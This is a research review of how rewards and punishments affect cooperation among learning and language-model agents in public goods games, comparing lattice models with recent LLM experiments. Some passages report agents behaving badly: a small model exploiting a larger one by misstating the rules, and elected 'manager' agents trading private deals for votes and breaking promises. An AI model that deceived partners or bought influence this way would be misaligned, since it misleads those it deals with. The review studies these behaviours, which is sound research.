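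Much of the work with Q-learners uses the prisoner's dilemma, which has no synergy factor to compare. In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (2024), cooperators on a lattice punish defecting neighbours with a fixed probability and lose some of their own payoff each time. Because every cooperator must sometimes punish, an agent can avoid this loss only by learning to defect. In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026), Du, Li and colleagues instead included each agent's reputation for cooperating in the reward from which it learns. This increased cooperation, but the clusters were less compact than those that form through copying. Combined players who spread by copying depend on compact clusters, so learning could also weaken them by making their clusters looser.

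The calculation of r > 5 assumes that neighbours don't react to what an agent does. Q-learners can value future rounds and respond to their surroundings, so these reactions may matter. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026), agents saw how many of their neighbours cooperated and were more inclined to cooperate when more did. Cooperation on the lattice was highest with about three neighbours. On networks where a few agents have many contacts, these hubs almost never cooperated, whereas hubs support cooperation when players copy each other.

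*Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to learned incentives on a lattice. Its agents learn to rate their neighbours, considering how the ratings will affect their own objectives. The neighbours then learn from these ratings and their game payoffs.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that adaptive reward schemes can greatly increase cooperation among Q-learners in public goods games. In most of the work it covers, however, agents base their decisions only on their own past actions. Other models combine Q-learning with the Fermi rule, so players learn from experience and also copy other players.

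Learners can also ignore other kinds of harm they cause. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026), agents on a ring were fixed as contributors or defectors but could learn where to move. When only contributors learned, they crowded around the richest places, and total welfare was 20 per cent lower than with random movement. Charging agents during training for the crowding they imposed on others recovered much of the loss. The designers set this charge, and the agents could not sanction each other.

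### Language models and Advantage Alignment

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) notes that independent learners in social dilemmas often become greedy and defect unless something changes their rewards or incentives. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found the same tendency in language models. They trained models from several families to maximise their own rewards in three two-player games, and the models learned to play greedily in all three. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated to some extent before training but lost this tendency as they learned.

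In Trust-and-Split, another of the games, two players divide ten coins. In each round, one player values a coin at 10 and the other at 1, but they must exchange messages to find out who values the coins more. If they always give all the coins to the player who values them more, each averages 50 per round. The trained models truthfully told each other how much they valued a coin but then both demanded all ten, which left each with an average of 27.5. A small model was also trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that did not learn during the game. The small model learned to exploit the larger one, sometimes by misstating the rules.

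Ordinary training strengthens an action in proportion to its advantage, A₁(t), the amount by which the agent did better than expected. Advantage Alignment, which Piche and colleagues adapted from earlier work on small networks, uses

A₁(t) + w × S(t) × A₂(t)

instead. A₂(t) is the partner's advantage, w is a positive weight, and S(t) is the sum of the agent's own earlier advantages, with recent rounds counting most.

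Suppose w is 0.5 and recent rounds have gone well for the agent, so that S is 2. An action that lowers the agent's payoff by 0.4 and raises its partner's by 1 scores −0.4 + 1 = 0.6, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat it. If recent rounds have gone badly and S is −2, the same action scores −1.4, while an action that lowers the agent's payoff by 0.4 and its partner's by 1 scores 0.6. The agent can therefore learn both to return favours and to retaliate, even when doing so lowers its own immediate payoff.

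A single weight controls both generosity and retaliation, much like the single disposition in strong reciprocity theory, so training can't strengthen retaliation while dropping generosity. In Szolnoki and Perc's game, by contrast, a combined player's neighbours can copy a punisher and stop rewarding.

In Trust-and-Split, agents trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 41.6 when they played each other. They lost only slightly to greedy opponents, and a new learner trained against them found that cooperating was its best response. However, they exploited partners who always cooperated, and two of eight training runs ended in greedy play. Training requires access to the other agent's advantages, but the trained agent does not need them.

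These results come from two-player games, where neither player can leave retaliation to someone else. In a group of five, an agent that withholds its contribution to punish one defector also harms the other three members. If the defector then contributes more, those three benefit as much as the agent that retaliated.

### The missing experiment

No study appears to let learned reward and learned punishment compete as reward and punishment do in the 2013 model. Dong and colleagues' agents can both reward and punish, but they do not play on a lattice, and their training discourages contributors from specialising. In lattice studies where designers set the incentives, agents cannot keep more of their payoff by rewarding or punishing less.

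A direct test would let learning agents on a lattice choose among the four strategies. Agents that learn only from their immediate payoffs should give up the combined strategy at any r and β, apart from occasional exploration. A second group of agents would also account for how their rewards and fines change what others learn. Comparing the two groups would show whether the second group keeps the combined strategy or switches between rewards and fines instead.

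## What language-model agents do when they can both reward and punish

Agents built on large language models have learned from human writing, so they already have habits when they start a game. Researchers can explain the rules to such an agent in plain words, let it reward and fine the other players, and see what it does. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek.

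### A choice between two groups

Seven agents, all running the same model, played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent first joined one of two groups, only one of which allowed sanctions (rewards and fines). It received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pot, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among that group's members. Every agent also got another 20 tokens, which members of the group with sanctions could spend on rewarding or fining one another, keeping the rest. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a fine took 3 tokens from the recipient.

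Each agent finished the round with 52 tokens if all seven joined the same group and contributed everything, and with 40 if nobody contributed. In a group of seven, a contributed token returned only 0.23 tokens to the agent who gave it, so conditions were harsher than on Szolnoki and Perc's lattice at r = 2.5, where a contributed unit returned half a unit.

Agents could see what everyone had done in recent rounds, but the program renumbered the agents each time, so they could not tell who had rewarded or fined them. They could not send messages, and the prompt did not give them a goal.

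The design comes from *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006), an experiment in which people chose repeatedly between a group with sanctions and one without. As Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe it, people moved towards the group with sanctions even when they had first preferred the other. By the final periods, 93 per cent chose sanctions, and contributions in that group were close to the maximum.

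| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Choosing sanctions | Fines per reward | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | 93% (final periods) | 1.66 | not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
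| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The o1 and o3 models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and they contributed less than the other four models. The figures for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each, and the rest come from five runs each.

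Llama's agents contributed about as much as people did, but they gave about 17 rewards for every fine. People fined more often than they rewarded, which no model did.

Fines can fail when players can leave their group, which a defector on the lattice cannot do. One o1-mini agent joined the group with sanctions in round 1 and contributed 10 tokens, but the other members fined it so heavily that it finished the round with about −11. In round 2 it moved to the other group and contributed nothing, and it was still free riding there in round 10.

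### What a token buys

Unlike the rewards on Szolnoki and Perc's lattice, a reward in this game moves a token from one agent to another without creating wealth. If seven agents each give ten reward tokens and receive ten, they all finish where they started. A fine removes three tokens from its target for each token the punisher spends.

At a straight border on the lattice, incentives at these values would add 3.5 to a combined player's payoff lead over the defector opposite. All of that gain would come from fines, so a cluster of rewarders would resist defectors no better than a cluster of plain cooperators.

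Combined players would also lose their protection against punishers, because they would earn 3.5 less than punishers at a straight border between the two groups. A player on the lattice would do better to punish and never reward.

Rewards can still influence behaviour if agents give them only to contributors. In a group of seven, an agent loses 15.4 tokens by contributing all 20. If each of the other six spent 1 token on fining a defector, the defector would lose 18 and end up with less than if it had contributed. To get the same effect from rewards, each of the six would have to give every contributor 3 tokens.

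Once everyone contributes, fines cost nothing, but rewards of this size require each agent to hand out 18 tokens every round and rely on getting 18 back. An agent that kept contributing but stopped rewarding would gain 18 tokens each round, and the others could not single it out later because of the renumbering. The same second-order free riding undermines the combined strategy in the 2013 model.

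Llama's agents may really have spent this much. Rewards can't change a group's average payoff, but each token spent on a fine destroys 4 tokens in total. Given their contributions, Llama's agents would have averaged 51.2 tokens a round without fines. They averaged 46.8, which implies that each agent spent about 1.1 tokens a round on fines. At the reported ratio, each agent would have spent roughly 18 tokens a round on rewards, nearly the whole allowance.

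This estimate is rough because it assumes that the ratio counts tokens and that fines explain the whole shortfall. But the same calculation for GPT-4o gives almost no fines, which matches its ratio of 0.00. The difference in fines also explains how GPT-4o's agents could earn more than Llama's while contributing 5 tokens less.

### Why the agents rewarded one another

The agents had to explain each decision, and some of Llama's explanations concern groups where everyone was already contributing fully. One agent decided to reward all the others equally, to keep cooperation going and because the data from earlier rounds showed a preference for rewards. In another explanation, an agent proposed the combined strategy of rewarding full contributors and possibly punishing the rest, "if there were any".

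A low ratio of fines to rewards is weak evidence that a model avoids fines, because the ratio also depends on how many defectors the model meets. If a combined player spends equally on every companion, its ratio equals the number of defectors around it divided by the number of contributors. In Llama's runs, no agent contributed 5 tokens or fewer, and agents contributed at least 15 in 92 per cent of cases, so a combined player in those groups would also have rewarded far more than it fined. People fined more than they rewarded even though most of them came to contribute a lot, which looks more like a real preference for fines.

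Some of the agents' explanations show little grasp of what rewards could do. In the final round, round 15, a Llama agent suggested favouring agents who had received few rewards so far, to encourage them to keep cooperating. It could not have known which agents those were, and there was no later round for the rewards to influence.

An o1-preview agent treated rewards as income. It noted that it had received 12 reward tokens in one round and 19 in the next, and concluded that rewarding others was building trust and would raise its payoff further. It earned 66 tokens in the second of those rounds. An agent that contributes everything can get at most 52 without rewards, so at least 14 of the 66 came from the other agents' allowances, and mutual rewarding could not have given everyone such a payoff.

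Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the explanations by type. Among the models whose cooperation grew over time, 94 per cent of explanations for choosing a group mentioned increasing payoffs, but only 21 per cent of explanations for fines and rewards did. Explanations for fines and rewards more often mentioned encouraging cooperation (85 per cent), fairness or morality (35 per cent), and avoiding retaliation (31 per cent). Earnings therefore seem to have influenced the agents' choice of group much more than their fines and rewards. However, a model's explanation may not reveal what produced its choice, and GPT-4o was also one of the models in the experiment.

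Llama agents' contributions barely changed with the price of fines. They contributed 18.8 tokens when a fine took only 1 token for each token spent, and 18.5 when they had to spend 3 to take 3. These were single runs, and Llama agents rarely fined anyone, so there was little reason to expect the price to matter. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not vary the value of a reward, which would have been a better test of whether the effect of a reward influenced the agents' decisions to give one.

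### How many agents did both?

The published results do not show whether individual agents both reward and punish, because they give only one ratio of fines to rewards per model, combined across all its agents, rounds and runs. A ratio of about 0.06 would result if every agent spent 17 tokens on rewards and 1 on fines. It would also result if no agent did both, with 17 out of 18 only rewarding and the last spending as much on fines as each of the others spent on rewards.

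The ratios show that, with every model except GPT-4o, agents used both fines and rewards at some point, though not necessarily in the same group. Some runs may have had only fines and others only rewards. In one Llama run, for example, the agents had not fined anybody by round 13.

The published explanations cover only a few agents. The Llama agent gave rewards and kept fines in reserve. The o3-mini agent at medium effort chose the group with sanctions in every round and contributed 10 tokens each time. In the rounds quoted, it gave neither fines nor rewards because everyone else had also contributed 10. Neither agent clearly used both rewards and fines.

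The agents could easily have both rewarded and punished, since they were asked for a list of fines and a list of rewards each time they made a sanctioning decision. A fair count of how often they did both would include only rounds in which an agent had both a free rider and a high contributor in its group. In other rounds, an agent whose strategy is to do both looks like one that only rewards or only punishes.

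### When agents can only fine

In later experiments with fines but no rewards, fines did not raise contributions as they do among people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model family from Alibaba. Four agents played ten rounds, and each received 20 tokens per round. Each token put in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four agents, and each token spent on a fine again took 3 tokens from the agent being fined.

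| Players | Final contribution without fines | Final contribution with fines | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | +12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 9.8 | 9.5 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | −2.20 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −2.32 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | −1.97 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | −2.18 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.51 |

The first column explains part of the contrast with people. Without fines, people's contributions fall from round to round until they are small, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models therefore had less to gain from fines. But the largest model still kept 12 of its 20 tokens in the final round, and fines did not change that.

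Agents running on the models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters also fined the wrong players, in that those who contributed more received more fines. Retaliation does not explain this, because agents who had been fined were hardly more likely to fine others in the next round. Only agents running on the 32-billion-parameter model clearly directed their fines at low contributors. Teo treats the pattern as provisional because it varied with the wording of the instructions. The program also counted unreadable answers as no fine, so the agents may have intended more fines than it recorded.

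In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran almost the same game with a wider range of small open models. The option to fine lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that could be compared, in one case by about half the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent most on fines, and did not change in the two models that never imposed one. This suggests that the fines themselves lowered contributions, although agents may also have fined more because contributions were already falling. Several other models contributed nearly everything without fines, so fines could not have raised their contributions much.

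Larger models can at least explain the purpose of a fine. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) put four models, including Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, in groups whose members could fine but not reward each other. One DeepSeek agent called spending 1 token to take 3 from another player "a worthwhile investment". That player had contributed 10 tokens, while others had contributed 12 to 15. When both rewards and fines were available, agents running the same model had overwhelmingly chosen rewards. However, the DeepSeek agent had just read a lesson from an earlier game that stressed the importance of punishment, so it may have been following that advice.

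Madmoun and Lahlou also let agents send each other one word before contributing. With a multiplier of 1.6, contributions rose from 48 to 71 per cent of the maximum, but average payoffs fell from 184 to 128 tokens. They report that agents who signalled an intention to cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4, everyone contributed fully and payoffs rose slightly. But in a group of four, that multiplier returns each contributed token to the giver in full, so agents no longer had any reason to hold back.

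### Newer models defect with or without reasoning

As of December 2026, the models in the 2025 experiment are old, and the contrast between reasoning models and other models has not held up in one-shot games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) compared six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a small Qwen model nearly always defected when they played once with no other arrangement in place. Gemini did so with its reasoning on or off. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and it contributed in only about a fifth of public goods games.

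*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found the same in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where eight newer models defected essentially every time and GPT-4o again did not. Most of the newer models switched to cooperating when they received a score indicating that the other player was very similar to them.

These results don't show that newer models would free ride in the 2025 game. Tewolde and colleagues told their agents to maximise their own points, and with no later round, the agents had no reason to encourage others to cooperate. GPT-4o mostly free rode in their public goods game but never did so over 15 rounds in the earlier experiment. Still, reasoning can't be the only cause of defection, because models now defect without it.

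Some recent models follow their own payoffs very closely. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), agents chose whether to make a query, which was profitable for them only if they kept a large enough share of the benefit. With no extra cost, the break-even share was 35 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at about 33 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 at about 32. Agents this sensitive to their own earnings would probably not keep spending their allowance on anonymous rewards that return nothing to them, and they might leave fining to others for the same reason.

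### Agreements that make defectors pay

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues tested ways of sustaining cooperation other than letting agents pay to fine or reward one another. They measured how much of the possible gain from full cooperation the agents obtained.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, with information about their past | 23–32% |
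| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

Under the contract rule, agents proposed payments that depended on what each player did, then voted on the proposals. The payments had to add up to zero, so whatever one player lost, others gained. In the three-player public goods game, a player gains 0.5 by defecting. A contract that makes a lone defector pay 0.6, split between the two contributors, removes this gain and rewards each contributor with 0.3.

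Such a contract both fines and rewards, as a combined player does, but the defector pays for both. Once it is in force, nobody can save anything by leaving enforcement to others. The rewards are plain transfers, as in the 2025 game, and they work here because defectors fund them, not other contributors.

Contracts helped some agents more than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114 per cent of the gain it would have made under full cooperation, while Claude averaged 56 per cent and GPT-4o 45 per cent. Some agents evidently accepted terms, or made choices under them, that mainly benefited others.

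Language-model agents may also prefer such arrangements when they design rules themselves. In 30 runs of *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed what rules their society should have. They often proposed penalties, but always ones administered by the simulation or an overseer. They never proposed that members pay to fine one another.

### A manager who can do both

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of both rewards and punishment on more recent models. Groups of five played a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, and only one agent in each group, the manager, could reward and punish. The manager saw what everyone contributed and could spend up to 10 tokens a round on fines and another 10 on rewards. Each token spent on a fine took 3 from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave it 3, so rewards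 created wealth, as in Szolnoki and Perc's model. The manager's spending came out of its own earnings, and the prompt told every agent to maximise its earnings. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, none of which is among the strongest available in late 2026.

Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok's agents contributed something in 16 per cent of cases when they had no manager and could not exchange messages, in 95 per cent when they could exchange messages but had no manager, and in every case when they had both. They attribute the rise from 16 to 100 per cent to enforcement, but communication can explain nearly all of it. The same is true of Qwen, whose agents contributed in 62 per cent of cases with messages alone and in 56 to 76 per cent with a manager as well.

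The managers may rarely have fined or rewarded anyone. In six pairings where a manager running one model supervised four agents running another, the results list no fines or rewards, yet the agents contributed in at least 91 per cent of cases. Elsewhere, Seyedin and colleagues describe Claude as using its budgets actively and Grok as relying on punishment alone, but they give no counts for either model. Their possible settings include managers who could only fine or only reward, but none of their twelve experiments compares these with managers who could do both.

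A manager faces less competition than a combined player does. An agent that would punish without rewarding can replace a manager only by winning an election, and challengers rarely won. When all the agents ran the same model, the manager won all 27 elections. In mixed groups, challengers won 4 of 48.

Agents also promised rewards when campaigning to become manager. One Claude agent told another that it would reward cooperators if elected, and asked for its vote. When the manager's job came with a salary, agents running five of the six models offered private deals of this kind. Of the deals that could be traced, both sides kept only 18 per cent, and the manager broke its promise in a third.

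## Whether the model's result carries over to AI agents

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let language-model agents reward and fine one another, but no agent could copy the strategy of one that earned more. In Szolnoki and Perc's model, such copying usually eliminates the combined strategy. The model's result can apply to AI agents only if some process spreads the strategies that earn most. Whether it does also depends on who the agents interact with, what rewards and fines cost them, and how their behaviour changes.

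### What copying could mean for AI agents

Operators can replace a model that does badly with one that does well for somebody else. They can also share prompts that work, or let their agents share them. Developers can retrain a model on its most successful runs, which makes the behaviour in those runs more common.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) argues that deployed agents meet the three conditions for evolution. Agents vary because they run on different models and prompts. Behaviour passes from earlier models to later ones, and from one agent to another. Users and developers favour the agents that do their tasks best.

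Whether this process removes costly rewards and fines depends on which payoffs people compare. Players in the 2013 model compare what they have left after paying for rewards and fines. An operator would notice that spending by looking at the bill, but not by counting completed tasks. Retraining also differs from copying a neighbour because it can change every agent that runs the retrained model at once. Clusters of different strategies then can't form, and players who both reward and punish can beat defectors only in clusters.

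Selection can remove costly behaviour without anyone intending it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Every answer earned 100 units, right or wrong, and every token (a word or part of a word) that an agent wrote cost 1 unit. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new agent that used a rewritten version of a successful agent's prompt. The agents knew nothing about the payments and remembered nothing from earlier rounds.

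Average token use fell from 309 to 160, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. Agents that worked through the problem wrote more and so went bankrupt sooner, even though the payments did not favour wrong answers. In a control where the program replaced agents at random, accuracy and token use rose somewhat but not significantly, so rewriting the prompts does not explain the decline.

An agent also uses tokens to judge its companions, so a charge on tokens could discourage rewarding and punishing even if the rewards and fines themselves were free. But selection in this market was unusually harsh. An agent that used 309 tokens a round lost 209 units each time and went bankrupt in the fifth round. In the model, with r = 2.5, β = 0.55 and γ = 0.1, a combined player surrounded by others like it earns 1.95 per group and would save only 0.1 by becoming a punisher. An operator who compared two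 agents on a few tasks could easily miss that difference.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, told three recent models to act either selfishly or for the group, and had each model write strategies for several games as computer code. They then simulated 512 users who copied one another's choice of model and attitude by the Fermi rule. In larger groups, selfish attitudes came to dominate and total payoffs were low.

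One reason for this is that the synergy factor in their public goods game was 2 whatever the group's size, so a contributed unit returned 1/2 of a unit to its giver in a group of 4 but only 1/32 in a group of 64. The agents could not reward or fine anyone, so the simulation shows how copying can spread free riding but not how copying affects the use of rewards and fines.

### Partners, prices and changes in behaviour

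On the lattice, players have fixed neighbours and copy only them. Agents that look after adjoining parts of a system may also deal with the same few partners for a long time. But in an example from Willis and colleagues, anonymous assistants share an online service with limited capacity and affect one another only by slowing it down.

The combined strategy needs agents to copy locally as well as keep the same partners. Agents with fixed partners might still copy from anywhere, such as a public library of prompts. A combined player's instructions could then appear at isolated points across the network, where combined players do worse than the defectors around them.

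In the 2013 model, giving a reward or a fine always lowers the giver's own payoff. But an AI agent can give a good rating with almost no effort, and it can punish a free rider by refusing to help, which takes less effort than helping. Other incentives, such as checking a partner's work, use computing time that somebody has to pay for.

Deciding who deserves a reward or a fine can also use up resources. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) reports evolutionary simulations in which selfish language-model agents did badly in every setting. Agents that helped only those who helped others did best when they could see each agent's type. When judging others used up resources, agents that helped everyone did best. Agents that help everyone resemble plain cooperators, who exploit both punishers and combined players.

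Szolnoki and Perc also gave rewards and fines the same strength and the same cost. A platform's designer could set equal terms too, but few experiments with language models have done so. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, for example, a token spent on a fine took away much more than a token spent on a reward added.

A player on the lattice keeps doing the same thing until it copies someone, whereas language-model agents change more readily. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had agents play repeated games, including a three-player public goods game. How much the agents cooperated varied with the incentives, the model and the language of the instructions (English or Vietnamese), and they shifted towards defection near the end of the game. Such an agent could stop rewarding others without copying anyone. Developers can limit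 these changes by having the model write its strategy as code, although the code may still respond to what other players do.

The 2013 model has no mutation, so a lost strategy never returns. Among AI agents, new models and rewritten prompts keep introducing new behaviour, and these changes may favour one kind of behaviour over another. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, new Claude agents were often more generous than the agents whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes did not test this tendency separately.

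A consistent tendency of this kind could preserve the combined strategy. Take a well-mixed population of punishers and combined players, with no defectors. Suppose that rewriting turns punishers into combined players at a rate m and never does the reverse. The combined players' share, b, then changes at the rate

db/dt = (1 − b)(m − γb),

and settles at m/γ. With γ = 0.1 and m = 0.02, a fifth of the population would keep using the combined strategy although it earns less. If m were above γ, the whole population would end up using it.

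### Experiments with selection and sanctions

Vallinder and Hughes's agents played a donor game. In each round, the program paired the agents at random, and one agent in each pair could give up some of its resources so that the other received twice that amount. Donors saw how generous the recipient had recently been. After 12 rounds, the six of the 12 agents with the most resources survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Each experiment ran for ten generations. In one version, donors could also spend some of their resources to take away twice that amount from the recipient.

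| Model | Encounters with punishment | Effect of the option to punish on average resources |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Large increase |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Small increase |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Large decrease |

These models are now old, and each result comes from only five runs. With 72 encounters per game and two games per generation, each model had 7,200 encounters across its five runs. At the published rate, Claude's agents punished only about four times, which can hardly have raised their resources directly. The prompt warned agents that others might punish them, so the threat alone may have raised resources. Chance may also explain the increase, because the results varied greatly between runs. The published rates combine all ten generations, so they don't show whether selection made punishment rarer.

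Donors could also punish stingy recipients by giving them less, which saved the donors resources instead of using them up. One Claude strategy from the tenth generation rewarded generous recipients by giving them more and punished those who had given less than 24 per cent by cutting its donations to them.

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), retaliation also carried no extra payoff penalty. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Most of the cooperative and neutral strategies began by cooperating and then copied the partner's last move. In populations of 12, players with higher payoffs were more likely to replace others with copies of themselves, until only one attitude was left.

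In populations that started with four players of each attitude, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies took over in 13 to 19 per cent of runs, depending on the prompt. They would have taken over in a third of runs if attitude made no difference. When each move had a 10 per cent chance of being accidentally reversed, they took over in 16 to 28 per cent, perhaps because players could no longer tell aggression from mistakes. Strategies that return both cooperation and defection can therefore survive selection, at least in games between two players, where no third player can retaliate instead.

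*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the game on the lattice. In its simulation, eight Llama agents ate in groups that split the bill equally, so ordering an expensive meal was a form of free riding. Punishers ordered cheap meals and fined free riders. Moralists did the same but also fined anyone who failed to punish. Reluctant cooperators ordered expensive meals until somebody fined them. One plain cooperator never fined anyone. After each of ten meals, agents could copy others' strategies by the Fermi rule.

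| Effect of a fine for each unit spent | Start with 3 moralists, 2 punishers, 2 reluctant and 1 plain cooperator | Start with 2 moralists, 2 punishers, 3 reluctant and 1 plain cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated to the agents | Reluctant cooperators take over | Reluctant cooperators take over |
| 3 units | Punishers and moralists remain | Only moralists remain |
| 6 units | Only moralists remain | Punishers and moralists remain |

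Costly punishment survived in all four runs with stated prices. Once everyone ordered cheap meals and no plain cooperators were left, punishers and moralists had nobody to fine, so they earned the same and which of the two survived was a matter of chance. The plain cooperator's disappearance is weak evidence that fining non-punishers works, because even if all strategies had earned the same, a strategy held by only one agent would eventually have died out in seven cases out of eight.

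The program copied the strategies, and the agents almost always followed the ones they were assigned. The experiment therefore shows that language models can carry out a punishing strategy, but not that they would choose to keep one. None of the agents gave rewards.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) replaced this mechanical copying with learning from examples. Its ten agents fished from a shared lake, saw what others did and earned, could punish one another, and voted on a common rule. Each run ended after 50 rounds, or earlier if the fish stock collapsed or an agent starved.

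Without information about successful peers or a common rule, groups lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Information about peers raised this to 17.6 rounds, and the vote alone raised it to 27.1. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents given only their peers' results may have imitated whoever was doing well in the short term. In the published settings, the cost of punishing was zero, so agents saved nothing by leaving punishment to others.

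None of these experiments let a strategy that pays for both rewards and fines compete with one that pays only for fines, so they leave the 2013 model's central prediction untested among AI agents.

### A network of coding agents

A hypothetical company runs one coding agent for each of many software components. The agents are arranged like the players on Szolnoki and Perc's lattice, and each can put one unit of computing time into the shared tests of each of its five groups. Every unit contributed saves the group 2.5 units in total, so r is 2.5.

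An agent can review a contributor's code, which lowers the reviewer's payoff by 0.025 units and raises the contributor's by 0.1375. It can also slow down a free rider's requests, which lowers its own payoff by 0.025 and the free rider's by 0.1375. Each agent has four companions in its group, so β = 0.55 and γ = 0.1. Some agents do both, some only penalise, and some free ride. Occasionally, an operator compares an agent with a neighbour and copies one agent's instructions to the other by the Fermi rule.

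At these values, Szolnoki and Perc's simulations ended in the D+P+B phase. Agents that both review and penalise would spread among free riders, agents that only penalise would spread among those that do both, and free riders would return once the reviews had stopped. All three types would survive, but the types found in any part of the network would keep changing.

This requires free riders at the start. Without them, agents that only penalise would probably take over, because they would receive reviews without writing any. The network must also be very large, because among a few hundred agents one of the three strategies would probably die out by chance. The cycle would also end if the cost of each review and penalty rose from 0.025 to just over 0.031, which corresponds to the critical γ of 0.124.

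Making reviews free to give would probably end the cycle, because agents that only penalise would lose their main advantage. They would spend as much as agents that both penalise and review in the same position. At the corner of a step in the border between the two types, the chance that a penalise-only agent passes on its strategy would fall from 73 to 50 per cent. At a straight border, the lead of the agents that also review would grow from 0.33 to 0.83. A single penalise-only agent among them would still be slightly ahead, because it would receive reviews from everyone around it. Free riders would therefore probably die out and the other two types would coexist, much as in the P+(RB) phase.

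If agents were matched with random partners, those that both reward and penalise would die out. With equal shares of the three types, agents that only penalise would earn 0.98 per group, free riders 0.97, and agents that do both 0.92. As agents that do both became rarer, penalising would become less profitable too, and free riders would take over. If only 5 per cent of agents were free riders at first and the other two types were equally common, agents that only penalise would take over instead.

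If all the agents behaved identically, copying would change nothing. A network of agents that review and penalise would stay that way, and each would earn 1.95 per group. But running the same model does not guarantee identical behaviour. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents all shared one model, yet their prompts differed enough for selection to favour some over others. If one agent's prompt changed so that it only penalised, it would earn 2.05, and operators would have a reason to copy it.

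### Can designers keep selection away from sanctions?

Those who expect selection to shape AI agents can point out that the cost-saving argument doesn't depend on any particular psychology. In any position, a punisher earns at least as much as a combined player, whatever r and β are. People, bacteria and AI agents would all face the same pressure if strategies with higher payoffs left more copies. The agents need not understand their situation, as Pilgrim and colleagues' market showed. Pilgrim and colleagues also cite Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that AI systems in ordinary use will eventually meet the conditions for selection, and note that others, including Boudry and Friederich, have questioned how serious or near the threat is.

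A designer can answer that these strategies don't have to compete. A company can write the duty to reward and penalise into every agent's instructions and forbid operators to change it. An agent then can't drop the duty by copying a neighbour, as a player on the lattice can. The company can also exclude spending on incentives from the scores it uses to choose between agents.

Designers could instead pay agents for rewarding and fining others. Nguyen and colleagues simulated such subsidies on their lattice and found that cooperation was highest when an institution subsidised both punishers and rewarders. Subsidising only plain cooperators did no better than having no institution, and charging both punishers and rewarders reduced cooperation almost to zero.

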